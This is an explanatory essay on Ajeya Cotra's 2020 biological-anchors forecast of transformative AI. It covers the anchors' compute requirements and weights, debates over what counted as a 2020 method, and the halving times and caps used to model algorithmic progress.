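# Algorithmic progress and new paradigms in compute-based forecasts of transformative AI

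## What the 2020 forecast calculated

A compute-based forecast estimates when an advanced AI system might arrive by treating computation as the scarce resource. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, then the year in which a developer could pay for that much. One of the first detailed attempts was Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra pictured this as world economic growth rising from roughly 3% a year to roughly 30%.

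The forecast considered one route to transformative AI, which was to train a single very large model. Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called parameters, over many examples until the network performs a task well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, describes a transformative model as one whose many running copies would together have the required impact. Developers might well reach transformative AI some other way, but this route resembles how they already built their best systems. It also gives a soft upper bound on the arrival date, because if brute-force training would work by some date, a cleverer approach might work sooner.

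The forecast measures computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Training runs use so many that the totals are usually written as powers of ten. Training AlphaStar, a system that plays StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra treated it as the most compute-intensive training run of 2019. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger than AlphaStar's.

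### Requirement and budget

Cotra split the forecast in two. One half is a probability distribution over the 2020 training requirement: the computation needed to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. The other half is a projection of what a developer could afford in each later year. Chips get cheaper, developers spend more, and researchers find algorithms that reach the same result with less computation. A transformative model comes within reach in the first year in which

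2020 requirement ≤ dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020

The first two terms on the right multiply to give physical computation. Multiplying that by the third term, the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year, gives effective compute. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares this adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation, because a fixed amount of computation could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012. Dividing the requirement by the algorithmic gain, and leaving only physical computation on the right, is mathematically equivalent. Cotra used this form, in which the requirement falls each year.

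*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar), a later comparison with the predictions of a forecasting tournament, lists Cotra's assumptions about the three trends. She assumed that the price of a FLOP would halve every 2.5 years. The price had recently been falling more slowly, and she considered the hardware figures the most likely in her report to be "knowably mistaken". She assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, then level off at about 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a ceiling she based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. She also assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, but she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main component of the model.

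### From a brain to a training run

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so the requirement needed an outside reference. Cotra took it from biology. A biological anchor is a quantity such as the computation a brain does in a lifetime, used to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI. The anchors that carry most of the weight start from the speed at which a human brain runs, and they turn it into a training cost with this formula:

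Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model does per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second, which for a language model is three or four words. P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of samples the model must learn from, with K and α fitted to earlier training runs. Cotra put α at about 0.8, so a model ten times larger needs about six times as many samples. Each sample also takes ten times as much computation to process, so the total computation for training grows roughly sixtyfold.

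H is the horizon length, the amount of experience, in subjective time, needed to tell whether a change to a model improved its performance. For a model that predicts the next word, H is very short. For a model that spends two subjective years writing a novel and is then graded, H is two years, and each sample takes tens of millions of times more compute. The relevant quantity is the effective horizon, which can be much shorter than the task. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, gives the example of an essay. Writing one looks like a long task, but a model that has learned to write a good next sentence could do it by repeating that short task.

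Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. The case for long horizons is based on how slowly neural networks learn. AlphaStar practised for 400,000 subjective years, whereas a professional StarCraft player trains for a few. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and she doubted that researchers could hand-write an algorithm that learns that fast. Training would have to find one, as evolution did. Judging which of two models learns better might then take as long as an animal generation, which is months or years.

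There are ways to reduce the need for training on long tasks. People can give feedback before the final results arrive, long decisions can be broken into short steps of reasoning, and skills from short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. In one toy model, Cotra gave a fixed fraction of the training data to the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon was 15 subjective minutes with a fraction of 0.8 and 4.4 subjective years with a fraction of 0.2. The evidence available in 2020 did not show which fraction was more realistic, so she divided the range of horizons into three bands, each spanning three orders of magnitude, and treated them as separate anchors.

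The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing about once a second, and Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She raised this to 10¹⁶ for the model to account for how well 2020 architectures compared with brains. Rohin Shah, commenting under *Draft report on AI timelines*, the forum post that released the report, explained why an adjustment like this is needed. The brain's speed does not change, so without an adjustment the same calculation done in 1980 would have given the same answer, as if algorithms had not improved in forty years.

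Next comes the size of the model. Typical networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and a model working at human speed might run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. Cotra settled on a ratio of about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, which gives P ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴, close to the number of synapses in the brain. With K at about 1,700, the formula then calls for some 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples. The central horizon in the middle band is 8.8 subjective hours, or about 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds. Multiplying through:

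10¹⁶ × (3.2 × 10⁴) × (6.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

Cotra's median for this anchor is lower, about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, because she combined full probability distributions for the inputs instead of multiplying their central values. This factor of seven is small compared with the thousandfold step from one band to the next. Even at the lower figure, the run would have cost $300 quadrillion at an optimistic 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, many times all the wealth in the world.

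### The six anchors and their weights

Instead of using the formula, the lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra added three orders of magnitude, partly because existing models already needed far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. She then assigned less probability to requirements low enough that companies could nearly have paid for them already, arguing that some company would have done so. This raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

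For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the total computation in all animal nervous systems at once, about 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Most of that second number comes from treating the average ancestor as a nematode worm. The genome anchor uses the earlier formula, with a brain-speed model and a horizon of years, but sets the parameter count to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million.

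| Anchor | Basis | Median 2020 requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-speed model, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-speed model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Brain-speed model, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
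| Long-horizon network | Brain-speed model, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Requirement larger than any anchor predicts | no estimate | 10% |

Later retellings sometimes print other figures. Epoch AI, for instance, gives the short-horizon network 15% and the long-horizon network 20%.

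Each weight is the probability that the anchor describes the smallest training run, measured in compute, that would have worked with 2020 methods. The weights are judgements, and Cotra said that readers with different priors could reasonably choose others. Her default was the long-horizon network, since it assumes an ordinary architecture and no shortcut around long horizons. She thought it 80% likely that this anchor or one requiring less compute would suffice, and adding the evolution anchor brought the total to 90%. Within the 80% she favoured the medium horizon, because tricks for shortening horizons seemed more likely to reduce compute by two or three orders of magnitude than by five or six. The calculation treated the remaining 10% as no transformative AI this century.

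A rough calculation for 2040 compares the budget with the requirement. If the price of compute halves eight times after 2020, a dollar buys about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP instead of 10¹⁷, and $100 billion buys 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If algorithms also halve the requirement every 2.5 years, ignoring the limits Cotra set on their total gain, that is equivalent to about 7 × 10³² FLOP in 2020 terms. This is comfortably above the short-horizon median requirement and well below the medium-horizon one. Without the algorithmic gain, $100 billion falls short of both.

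### The dates

Across all the anchors, the model gave a 10% chance that the computation to train a transformative model would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Epoch AI's summary. These probabilities are for affording one training run. Transformative AI could come later if data or suitable training environments ran short, or earlier if someone found a cheaper way to build it. Cotra guessed that such considerations roughly cancelled out around the middle of the century and rounded the median to 2050. According to Shah's comment under *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra regarded 2040 and 2080 as the earliest and latest medians one could plausibly defend.

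The report was a draft. In a post of 18 September 2020, Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the graphs in isolation. She had put most of her effort into the structure of the model, and the difficulty discussed here comes from that structure.

The forecast accounts for better methods by steadily halving the compute requirement, but the 2020 requirement also contains judgements about method: the tenfold allowance between brain and model, the ratio of computation to parameters, the number of samples, and the horizon. Cotra expected researchers to be better at shortening horizons in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and conceded that a more accurate model would shift probability towards short horizons over time. Moving from the long band to the short one lowers the requirement by about seven orders of magnitude, more than repeated halving could plausibly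 achieve before 2050. She also distinguished incremental progress from breakthroughs that make an impossible training run feasible. This raises the question of which improvements in method belong to the steady halving and which to the 2020 requirement.

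## What counted as a 2020 method

Whether an improvement counts toward the steady halving or the 2020 requirement depends on what researchers could already do in 2020. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021; an OOM is an order of magnitude), the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo quotes Cotra's definition of the requirement as how much computation a transformative model would need "if we had to do it using only current knowledge". Later summaries shorten this to "2020 machine learning architectures and algorithms" (Epoch AI) or architectures "available in 2020" (Hadshar). Cotra's baseline was looser than the fixed set of techniques, run on more computers, that either phrase suggests on its own.

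The 2020 condition applied to the world the model would enter as well as to the method. In a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Cotra explained that the model had to be transformative if someone dropped it into the world as it was then, causing the economy to double within a couple of years. She had in mind roughly a virtual human that could do a remote worker's job about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person. She thought such a system would be sufficient, though perhaps more than necessary.

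The baseline is generous about other inputs. It assumes that researchers in 2020 have all the data and training environments they need, as well as computers that nobody had built. Cotra expected that a long-horizon run would have to execute the model thousands of times a second, since training at human speed would take far too long, and the baseline assumes computers that can do this.

### A few years of effort

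Turning current knowledge into a training run still takes work. Nobody in 2020 had a working design for a run of 10³⁴ FLOP, so the requirement would have had no clear meaning if it had excluded all further research. Cotra allowed for "~2-5 years of trying", a period she took from her definition of technical difficulty.

She applied the allowance to several components of a training method. For the genome anchor, she asked whether researchers could design a suitable architecture in that time. For the lifetime anchor, she asked whether they could greatly reduce the amount of data a model needs. She also considered one way the long-horizon anchor might fail, which was that a transformative model could not be found by stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters step by step, or by any other optimisation technique that researchers could design "in a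 few years of effort".

A 2020 method was anything that a research effort starting from 2020 knowledge could produce by some point between 2022 and 2025. This definition includes some of the algorithmic progress that the forecast also counts separately. If progress halves the compute requirement every two to three years, two to five years of progress reduces it by a factor of 1.6 to 5.7. Counting that reduction twice makes little difference, because neighbouring horizon bands differ by a factor of a thousand.

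A large invention made within those years is harder to classify. The allowance limits how long researchers may work but not how much they may discover, whereas "only current knowledge" does seem to limit discovery. It is not obvious how to apply both conditions to a technique that needs one new idea and three years of work.

Kokotajlo turned the definition into a thought experiment in which computers become a trillion times faster in 2016 and AI researchers have five years to use them. A project that used 10²³ FLOP in the real world could use 10³⁵ in this scenario. Kokotajlo proposed treating the probability of transformative AI by the end of 2020 in this scenario as the probability that the 2020 requirement is at most 10³⁵ FLOP. He read Cotra's distribution as implying about 50%, while his own estimate was 90%.

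The scenario is easier to picture than the definition, but it allows more invention. Graduate students would have a trillion times more computation on their laptops, and after five years of experiments at that scale, the field would know things that nobody knew in the real 2020. Kokotajlo asked readers to ignore some side effects, such as a weaker incentive to develop parallel computing methods, but he did not exclude discoveries that the extra computation would make possible. Some of the gap between 50% and 90% could therefore come from the scenario's more permissive baseline, although he attributed it to a different judgement about what existing ideas could do at that scale.

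### Amounts of computation, not techniques

The anchors cover more than the particular techniques their names suggest. In footnote 21 of Part 3 of her report, Cotra wrote that she was construing them broadly. An anchor has worked out if researchers come up with any training run whose computation is "squarely in-distribution" for it, even if the run doesn't resemble the one sketched in the report.

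Kokotajlo's essay happens to supply good test cases, because three of his imagined projects each use about 10³⁵ FLOP:

- Developers train a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters and arrange many calls to it into organisations that divide up tasks. They then breed the best organisations over 50,000 generations.
- Developers simulate a planet of evolving creatures. They bring the cost down to a millionth of Cotra's estimate for natural evolution by starting with large-brained animals and rewarding intelligence directly.
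- Developers simulate a scanned human brain in biological detail, at about 10²⁵ FLOP per simulated year. They repeat this ten billion times with variations.

None of these three projects is the medium-horizon sketch, in which developers train a network of roughly brain speed on tasks lasting hours or days. But the median for that anchor is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, so if one of the three were the working method that needed the least compute, it would count under the footnote as a success for the medium-horizon network. This is true even of the simulated planet, which as a technique is much closer to the evolution anchor.

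A single band can also contain very different designs. Cotra listed three ways to use the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP. Developers could train a model a hundred times larger than the one in the neural-network anchors, using the usual amount of data for its size; train a smaller model on far more data; or let the model grow during training, as animal brains did over evolutionary time.

The bands also overlap, so a successful training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have fitted either the short-horizon or the lifetime anchor. Before Cotra reduced the probability of compute requirements that companies could nearly have afforded, the median of the lifetime anchor was 10²⁷ FLOP, and at least a tenth of the short-horizon distribution lay below that figure.

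The overlap has little effect on the dates, because the calculation adds all the distributions together before comparing the total with the budget. But it does affect what the weights mean. Cotra arrived at 30% for the medium-horizon network by thinking about a technique, but the forecast applies that weight to a range of computation, so it could turn out to be right because of a technique she had never considered.

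### How much invention each anchor needs

The sketches still matter because Cotra based her weights on them. Her default, the long-horizon network, requires the fewest new ideas. Researchers can use less compute only if they find a way around one of the default's assumptions. The short and medium horizons require techniques for shortening horizons to work well enough to replace most of the long training episodes.

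The genome anchor can require much more. It assumes 750 million parameters, several hundred thousand times fewer than the neural-network anchors do, so each parameter takes part in about 13 million operations per subjective second instead of about 30. Epoch AI describes the underlying idea as a search over architectures and algorithms that is far more efficient than evolution's because it can use gradients.

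Cotra doubted that researchers could design such an architecture in two to five years. They would have to work out how the genome directs the growth of a brain, or invent something equally compact without that knowledge. She saw this as a large step from machine learning towards ordinary programming. If it were easy, researchers would probably have done it already to save computation. It was also unclear whether gradient descent could search such a space of models.

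She found another interpretation more plausible. In it, researchers train an ordinary network with no new architecture, and genome size indicates how much of the training data must come from long tasks. She still saw evidence against the anchor. Mice and humans have genomes of almost the same size. If genome size set the cost, training a model with a mouse-scale brain to pick up new video games as fast as a person would have cost $2–3 million. Under the neural-network formula, it would have cost about $200 million. Nobody had built such a model despite various attempts, which is more surprising at the lower price. The anchor's 10% weight thus covers both the possibility of a major invention and the possibility that genome size happens to indicate how much long-task data an ordinary network needs.

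Cotra saw two routes to the lifetime anchor. One is a small model that does 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, has about as many parameters, and learns from samples lasting one to ten seconds. Her formula puts the training compute for such a model at roughly 10²³ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes the anchor's unadjusted 10²⁴ FLOP. But 10¹² FLOP per second is her estimate for a mouse brain, so the architecture would have to be far more efficient than anything natural selection found, which she thought quite unlikely.

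The other route keeps a brain-sized model and makes it learn from much less data. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, the anchor's adjusted median of 10²⁸ FLOP covers 10¹² seconds of experience. The formula requires about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples of at least a second each, so researchers would need to cut the data requirement at least 650-fold within a few years. They might try to build in some of what babies seem to be born with, such as an intuitive grasp of physics or a readiness to learn language. Cotra knew of no plausible path to a quick improvement on this scale. Although this anchor has the lowest compute requirement, it depends on more research progress than any other anchor.

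The evolution anchor, by contrast, assumes that human-designed architectures and optimisation save almost no computation compared with simulating natural selection from a primitive starting point, such as a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. Evidence from 2020 already suggested that they save more. By Cotra's estimate, AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar was clearly doing more than the tiny jellyfish-like animals that had the first neurons.

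Cotra also thought researchers could improve on evolution with smaller populations and cleaner tests of fitness. She left the median at 10⁴¹ FLOP anyway, partly because she might have underestimated evolution's computation in other ways. A lower median would also have fallen below the long-horizon anchor, which seemed odd for a hypothesis that human-designed optimisation is poor.

### Shah and Kokotajlo on scaling 2020 algorithms

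These differences came up in an online exchange between Kokotajlo and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Shah had said that developers could get transformative AI by literally scaling up 2020 algorithms, given good data and some engineering but no fundamental advances. Kokotajlo was surprised because he took this view to be more confident than Cotra's, and he asked whether Shah expected transformative AI sooner than she did. Shah did not remember any major difference between their views on this point.

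They turned out to be using the phrase differently. Kokotajlo suggested that the medium-horizon and genome anchors, and everything above them, arguably amount to a search for algorithms. They also need so much computation that he found it strange to say anyone "could" scale up to them. He had used "scaling" to mean anything within twelve orders of magnitude of the largest runs of 2020, or up to about 10³⁵ FLOP.

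Shah put no such limit on cost. He meant that there is "some obscene amount of compute" at which 2020 algorithms would work, once developers had the data and engineering needed to use it effectively. He pictured engineering "more like hyperparameter tuning and less like inventing Transformers". Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before a training run, such as the size of each training step. The transformer is the network design behind modern language models. On this view, all three neural-network anchors count as scaling.

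Shah's answer for the evolution anchor depended on the technique. He would count training neural-network agents by gradient descent in a simulated world as scaling 2020 algorithms, but not making random changes to a DNA-like string that specifies how to build a brain and keeping the changes that help. He also wasn't convinced that the anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP would clearly be enough for the neural-network version.

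The choice of rule has a large effect when applied to Cotra's own weights:

| What counts as "existing methods suffice" | Share of probability |
|---|---|
| Only anchors below the genome and medium-horizon ones (Kokotajlo, by technique) | 25% |
| Any requirement up to about 10³⁵ FLOP (Kokotajlo, by cost) | about 50% |
| The three neural-network anchors (Shah) | 65% |
| Those three plus evolution by gradient descent (Shah, at most) | 75% |
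| The long-horizon anchor or anything cheaper (Cotra) | 80% |
| Any of the six anchors (Cotra) | 90% |

The shares for rules based on technique are approximate because Cotra's footnote assigns the weights to amounts of computation. Shah did not say in the exchange where the lifetime anchor belongs, and he mostly ignored the genome anchor because he doubted that the usual scaling behaviour would hold for such a compact model. Even so, people who agree on every number in the distribution could give answers from 25% to 90%, depending on which rule they use.

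Shah's rule fits the report better than Kokotajlo's, which classifies methods by technique. Cotra counts long-horizon training as a 2020 method in her 80% figure, and the long-horizon sketch is the most conventional of the six. Kokotajlo's rule awkwardly counts the lifetime anchor, with its 650-fold reduction in data, as an existing method while treating longer training of a conventional network as a search for something new.

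Still, he had a reason to call expensive training a search. Cotra expected long-horizon training to work through meta-learning, in which gradient descent produces a model with its own, much faster way of learning. Gradient descent dates from before 2020, but the learning algorithm inside the model would be new, and no researcher would have designed it.

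## Improvement within existing methods as a falling compute requirement

Cotra divided algorithmic progress into two kinds. In "relatively incremental and steady progress", researchers keep refining architectures and learning algorithms, so the same result takes less computation each year. A "breakthrough" moves the training of a transformative model from "impossible", or astronomically difficult, to "broadly feasible". The forecast uses a trend line only for incremental progress, and could include breakthroughs only as a probability because their rate can't be read from a graph.

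### A halving time and a floor

For each anchor, Cotra chose a halving time, which is the number of years better algorithms take to cut the requirement in half, and a cap on the total improvement by 2100. In simplified form the rule is

requirement in year t = 2020 requirement × 2^(−(t − 2020) / halving time)

until the reduction reaches the cap. After that the requirement stays at its floor, however much more research people do. With a halving time of two years, a requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP falls to about 10³³ by 2030 and hits a thousandfold cap in about 2040.

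| Anchor | Halving time (years) | Cap on total improvement | Median at the floor (FLOP) | Years of halving needed to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 | 100-fold | 10²⁶ | 23 |
| Short-horizon network | 3 | 100-fold | 3 × 10²⁹ | 20 |
| Genome | 3 | 1,000-fold | 3 × 10³⁰ | 30 |
| Medium-horizon network | 2 | 1,000-fold | 3 × 10³¹ | 20 |
| Long-horizon network | 2 | 10,000-fold | 10³⁴ | 27 |
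| Evolution | 2 | 100,000-fold | 10³⁶ | 33 |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it. The short-horizon floor is slightly higher than a hundredfold cut from 10³¹ would give, presumably because of rounding. The usual summary, "two to three years", leaves out the slower lifetime anchor.

In a passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra explains varying the numbers because an anchor with a low compute requirement already assumes very efficient learning. Anyone who believes such an anchor should expect further savings to be fewer and harder to find. Someone who believes the evolution anchor thinks the methods of 2020 are very wasteful and therefore leave a lot to improve.

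On these numbers, every anchor reaches its floor between 2040 and 2053 if the halving starts in 2020. Hadshar lists the halving times as applying from 2025 to 2100, which would make each date five years later. Either way, most of the reduction in compute requirements from algorithmic progress has happened by about 2052, the model's median year. Once an anchor reaches its floor, only cheaper chips and larger budgets can make the training run affordable.

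The floors also keep the anchors in their original order. After all the incremental progress the model allows, long-horizon training still requires 10³⁴ FLOP, only a factor of three below the medium-horizon requirement in 2020. A technique that shortened training tasks from months to hours would therefore reduce the requirement in one step by nearly as much as the model allows for eighty years of refinement. Cotra treated such a technique as a reason to favour a different anchor, not as part of the halving.

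Each halving time and cap is a single number, whereas the 2020 requirement is a wide distribution. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that this makes the forecast overconfident. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, suggests that distributions for these inputs might have shown how much the forecast depended on them.

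### Where the rate came from

Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown (2020), *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, the study behind OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*. It held performance constant and measured how the compute needed to reach it fell. The target was the performance of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the study's version of AlexNet had the correct label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time.

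"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" estimates how much computation later networks needed to match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy. It multiplies the operations a network performs per image by the number of images in the training set, about 1.28 million, and by the number of passes through the set. AlexNet took 90 passes. EfficientNet-b0, published in 2019, took four and used about half as many operations per image, so it needed 44 times less computation. Over those seven years, the computation required halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

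Hernandez and Brown measured sixteen models, although Cotra described their study as covering six. The six were those that held the efficiency record at some point. Two of the others, VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50, needed more computation than AlexNet to reach its accuracy. The 16-month figure therefore tracks only the most efficient model available at each date. That is the right quantity for a forecast about a developer who can choose any published method.

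The exact factor is less certain than the trend. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. A smoother schedule for the size of the training steps often raised a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with little effect on its final accuracy. Measuring against a harder target, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50, gave almost the same halving time, 17 months.

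Compute requirements fell faster for other tasks. In machine translation, the transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less computation, a halving every six months. For the game of Go, the requirement fell eightfold in about a year. Hernandez and Brown cautioned that the Go result came mostly from one research group over a short time, and so is weaker evidence of the pace of a whole field.

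Hernandez and Brown also reported a much longer series from outside machine learning. Mixed-integer programming is a family of optimisation problems, such as scheduling, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. On a fixed set of 1,892 such problems and constant hardware, successive releases of commercial software halved the solution time every 13 months for 21 years, a speedup of roughly 700,000-fold. The head of one of the software companies designed the benchmark, which gave him a reason to show large gains. Hernandez and Brown also knew of no related field where measured progress had been greater.

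Cotra's other source, Grace's 2013 survey *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, predates most of the deep learning boom. It found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware, usually through small improvements that formed "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". The areas included chess, Go, physics simulation and mixed-integer programming. For chess and Go, Grace estimated how much of the improvement in playing strength came from faster computers and credited the rest to software. Grace considered these estimates optimistic because people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast.

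These results are hard to convert into halving times. Researchers often reported machine-learning progress as percentage accuracy. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, noted in its summary of the survey that gains on this measure had been steeply diminishing. A percentage point near the top of the scale can represent far more progress than one lower down. Cotra did not examine the survey in detail but relied on Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to her project who knew the results and thought they were consistent with a halving every 13 to 36 months.

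### Why Cotra chose a slower pace

Cotra started from these figures and lengthened them. Image classification and mixed-integer programming are narrow problems with clear benchmarks, and large groups of researchers could work directly on improving the score. Nobody can do that for a transformative model, because none exists to measure. The compute it requires can fall only as a by-product of other work, for instance if a better architecture for language models happens to carry over. A transformative model might also depend on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control, and all of them would have to need less compute before the total requirement fell.

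Cotra gave no formula for the adjustment. Hadshar tried to reconstruct one by guessing that the unadjusted range began at 14 months. Multiplying that by 1.7 gives about two years, Cotra's figure, and multiplying 21 months by 1.7 gives about three years. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" here and expected some readers to prefer a faster pace than the evidence showed. She said she had done "very little research" on the subject.

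The forecasting tournament helps show how much the choice mattered. In 2022, its superforecasters, who were chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions, gave answers about future efficiency on ImageNet that imply a halving every 1.6 years. Hadshar put this figure into Cotra's model, then multiplied it by 1.7 to get 2.7 years, and found that the outputs did not shift significantly. The caps partly explain this, since a thousandfold improvement starting in 2025 takes 16 years at the faster pace and 27 at the slower one. The requirement is therefore at or near its floor by 2050 in both cases.

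Cotra's main source contained a good argument for adjusting in the other direction. A study of this kind can measure progress only after someone has achieved a result, so it leaves out the progress that made the result possible. Hernandez and Brown gave the example of DQN, an early system that learned to play Atari games. Scaling it up until it played Go as well as AlphaGo, a later system that specialised in the game, could easily have taken a thousand times more computation than AlphaGo used. They suspected that efficiency often improves faster before a capability first appears than afterwards, and warned that the 44-fold figure "may strongly underestimate" progress in image classification.

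Transformative AI had not yet been achieved, so all the progress that mattered for the forecast was progress made before a first success. Some of it would count as breakthroughs in Cotra's sense, but not all of it. Cotra's point about narrow benchmarks and this one about first achievements are both plausible, and in 2020 there was little data to decide between them. Evidence since then supports the faster pace for language models, where Astral Codex Ten cites a measured gain of about threefold a year.

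### New designs inside the steady rate

The word "incremental" suggests small adjustments to a fixed design. The ImageNet record-holders were all new designs:

| Network | Year | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
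| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

All factors are relative to AlexNet, and a value below one means an increase. GoogLeNet did more work on each pass but learned in far fewer passes. Its designers were inspired by sparsity, the idea of leaving out most connections between units. ShuffleNet saved computation mainly by reducing the work in each pass. EfficientNet's designers gave much of the credit to an automated search over architectures.

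The series also includes batch normalisation, an invention that looks a little like a breakthrough. It keeps the signals inside a network on a stable scale during training, and its inventors reported a 14-fold saving on a related task. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train a ShuffleNet without it, the network failed to learn at all, though they thought very careful starting values might have made it work. Their evidence suggests that, depending on the rest of the setup, the technique could either give a 14-fold saving or determine whether a network trains at all.

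ResNet-50, built around residual connections that let signals skip over layers, needed almost twice as much computation as the older GoogLeNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy. ShuffleNet and EfficientNet also use residual connections, and each held the record for reaching that accuracy with the least computation. A major idea can therefore increase the computation needed for an old result when it is introduced, then reduce it a few years later as part of another design.

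The steady rate is a line drawn through these uneven steps, with no new record between 2014 and 2017. It includes gains from changes in architecture, so when Cotra projected it forward, she was assuming that new architectures would keep arriving, although these were all still neural networks trained by gradient descent. The halving therefore covers more than "refining 2020 methods" implies. This helps her case in one respect, because a forecast that assumed no new designs would have had no historical rate to use.

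The rate and the requirement, however, are based on different baselines. Hernandez and Brown compared later networks with those of 2012 scaled up by "nothing more clever" than extra computation, parameters, data and some tuning. They had first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with vast computing power, but dropped the idea because nobody could observe the answer. Cotra's 2020 requirement is much closer to that question, because it assumes researchers have two to five years to develop a method. A strong team with that much time in 2012 might have found batch normalisation or a sparser design. Measured from such a baseline, the gain to 2019 would have been smaller than 44-fold.

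### Twenty-five years of halving

Small differences in the pace of algorithmic progress compound over decades into very large differences in the compute requirement. Suppose training a transformative model with 2020 methods takes 10³⁴ FLOP, close to the medium-horizon median, and algorithms improve for 25 years without a cap.

| Pace of improvement | Total gain by 2045 | Requirement in 2045 (FLOP) | Year the gain passes 1,000-fold |
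|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 3 years | 320-fold | 3 × 10³¹ | 2050 |
| Halving every 2.5 years | 1,000-fold | 10³¹ | 2045 |
| Halving every 2 years | 5,800-fold | 2 × 10³⁰ | 2040 |
| Halving every 16 months | 440,000-fold | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2033 |
| Threefold gain each year | 850-billion-fold | 10²² | 2026 |

The slowest and fastest rows differ by more than nine orders of magnitude, more than the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors do. With Cotra's thousandfold cap, the last four rows all end at 10³¹ FLOP and differ only in when the requirement reaches that level.

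The bottom row is hard to take literally as a forecast about one method. Its 10²² FLOP is about a tenth of what AlphaStar's training run used in 2019, and about a hundredth of the computation a human brain does in its first 32 years. A model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, as the medium-horizon anchor assumes, would use up that compute in about two weeks of experience. At the anchor's central horizon of 8.8 subjective hours, it could attempt fewer than 40 tasks. Training on so little would require a far smaller model, far shorter tasks, or an ability to learn from a few dozen examples. With any of these changes, the result would no longer be the medium-horizon network trained with less compute. Some cap on the reduction is therefore reasonable if the anchor is to keep its meaning.

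The right level for the cap is much less clear. At the measured ImageNet pace, the requirement in 2045 is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about the same as the lifetime anchor's in 2020. Cotra gave that anchor only 5% weight, partly because it needed such a large cut in data within a few years. Yet 25 years of ordinary improvement would lower the requirement to the same level without any large leap. With that much compute, a brain-speed model could still practise some 70 million tasks of 8.8 hours each, so the original description would not be obviously wrong.

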